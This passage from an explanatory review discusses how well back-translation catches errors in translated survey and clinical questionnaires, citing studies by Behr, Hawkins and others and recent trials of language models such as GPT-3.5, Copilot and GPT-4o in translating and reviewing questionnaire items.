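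Epstein and colleagues concluded that back-translation had a moderate impact, while a committee helped ensure accurate content. Patients may answer a slightly mistranslated question much as they would a correct one, so the similar statistics don't mean that the four versions were equally faithful. The experiment also covered only one questionnaire and two related languages. But *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire*, which describes a Swedish translation, also reports that the committee found problems of meaning that the back-translation missed.

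### What back-translation misses in surveys

Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. Additional people who compared the original questions with the back-translations didn't consistently find the same problems as the official reviewers. Native speakers then checked the translations directly, and Behr found that back-translation had revealed some problems but had also caused many false alarms and left many problems hidden.

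*Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) gives one example of back-translation exposing a real mistake and one of a false alarm. In the first, "campaigning" in a question about charities came back from German as "election campaigning". In the second, "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", although the translation was acceptable.

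The hidden error was in "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German version used "depressiv", which suggests a depressive illness more strongly than the English does. The back-translator correctly translated it as "depressed", which matched the original. The English word covers both low spirits and illness, so even a perfect back-translation could hide the difference.

An experiment planned by Behr and Hanke compared back-translation with a team method, in which several translators and reviewers discuss the translation in the target language. The initial German translations had 29 problems. After back-translation and correction, 22 remained, whereas none remained in the team's final version. The team method involves more people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the German directly. As in the French experiment, the effect on respondents was small. Answers to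 five of the 15 tested questions differed significantly between the versions, and only one of those differences was clearly due to an error left after back-translation.

### Letting the questionnaire's author take part

Back-translation can be useful even if it finds few errors. Hawkins, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Translation method is validity evidence for construct equivalence*, accept that it doesn't improve a translation's quality, but use it so that a questionnaire's author, who may not read the target language, can discuss the translation with people who do.

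In their method, translators receive a written explanation of what each question is meant to measure. The back-translator sees neither these explanations nor the original questions. A chairperson, usually one of the questionnaire's authors, marks doubtful words in the back-translation, then spends three to four hours going through the questions with the translators and other native speakers. If a phrase in the English seems strange, the translators can say whether it is wrong in their language or was just back-translated badly. This should reduce the harm from false alarms.

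Hawkins and colleagues counted 259 changes to the first drafts of nine translations of a health literacy questionnaire. The most common reason, which accounted for 99 of them, was that a word or phrase was too complex. Back-translation is poorly suited to finding such wording, because a formal word and an everyday one can both return as the same English word. The native speakers in the meeting can notice the difficulty when they read the translation itself.

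### Language models in questionnaire translation

Researchers have begun to use language models for several of these steps, but the evidence is still limited. McKown, Arnold and colleagues (*Use of AI within COA linguistic validation and eCOA migration processes*, 2026) searched for studies published up to July 2024 on using AI to translate clinical trial questionnaires. None of the 553 abstracts they screened met their criteria. Existing guidelines for such questionnaires call for at least one back-translation and interviews with patients who speak the target language.

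*Using AI in Forward-Backward Translation of Questionnaires* (Andersen, 2026) describes a project that used GPT-3.5 and Microsoft Copilot to translate 26 questionnaire items about prostate cancer screening from English into Polish and back. Two Polish speakers read the first translations and found major problems in two of GPT-3.5's items and three of Copilot's. The main problem was that the models added or dropped words such as "not", which reversed factual statements.

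The Polish speakers corrected these errors before the models translated the text back, and the back-translation then showed only minor differences in wording. It is therefore unclear whether back-translating the uncorrected text would have exposed the errors. A model might have restored a missing "not" based on medical facts in its training data. Interviews with three Polish men later led the project to replace "nieco" with the more everyday "trochę". Both words mean roughly "a little", so the English would probably have been the same.

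Translators can also omit the back-translation. Sørensen, Gram-Hanssen and Rosenberg (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, compared a ChatGPT-4 translation of a hernia questionnaire into Danish with one made by the traditional forward-and-back method. Participants in the randomised, blinded study did not significantly prefer either. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT-4 could replace the traditional method if people checked the translation and pretested it before clinical use.

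A language model can also replace the human reader who compares the original with the back-translation. McKown and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4o sorted differences into harmless ones and ones that needed review. On about 1,000 words, it outperformed translators with more than five years' experience. Such a model might compare the English texts more consistently than Behr's reviewers did, but it would still need the German text to flag "depressiv".
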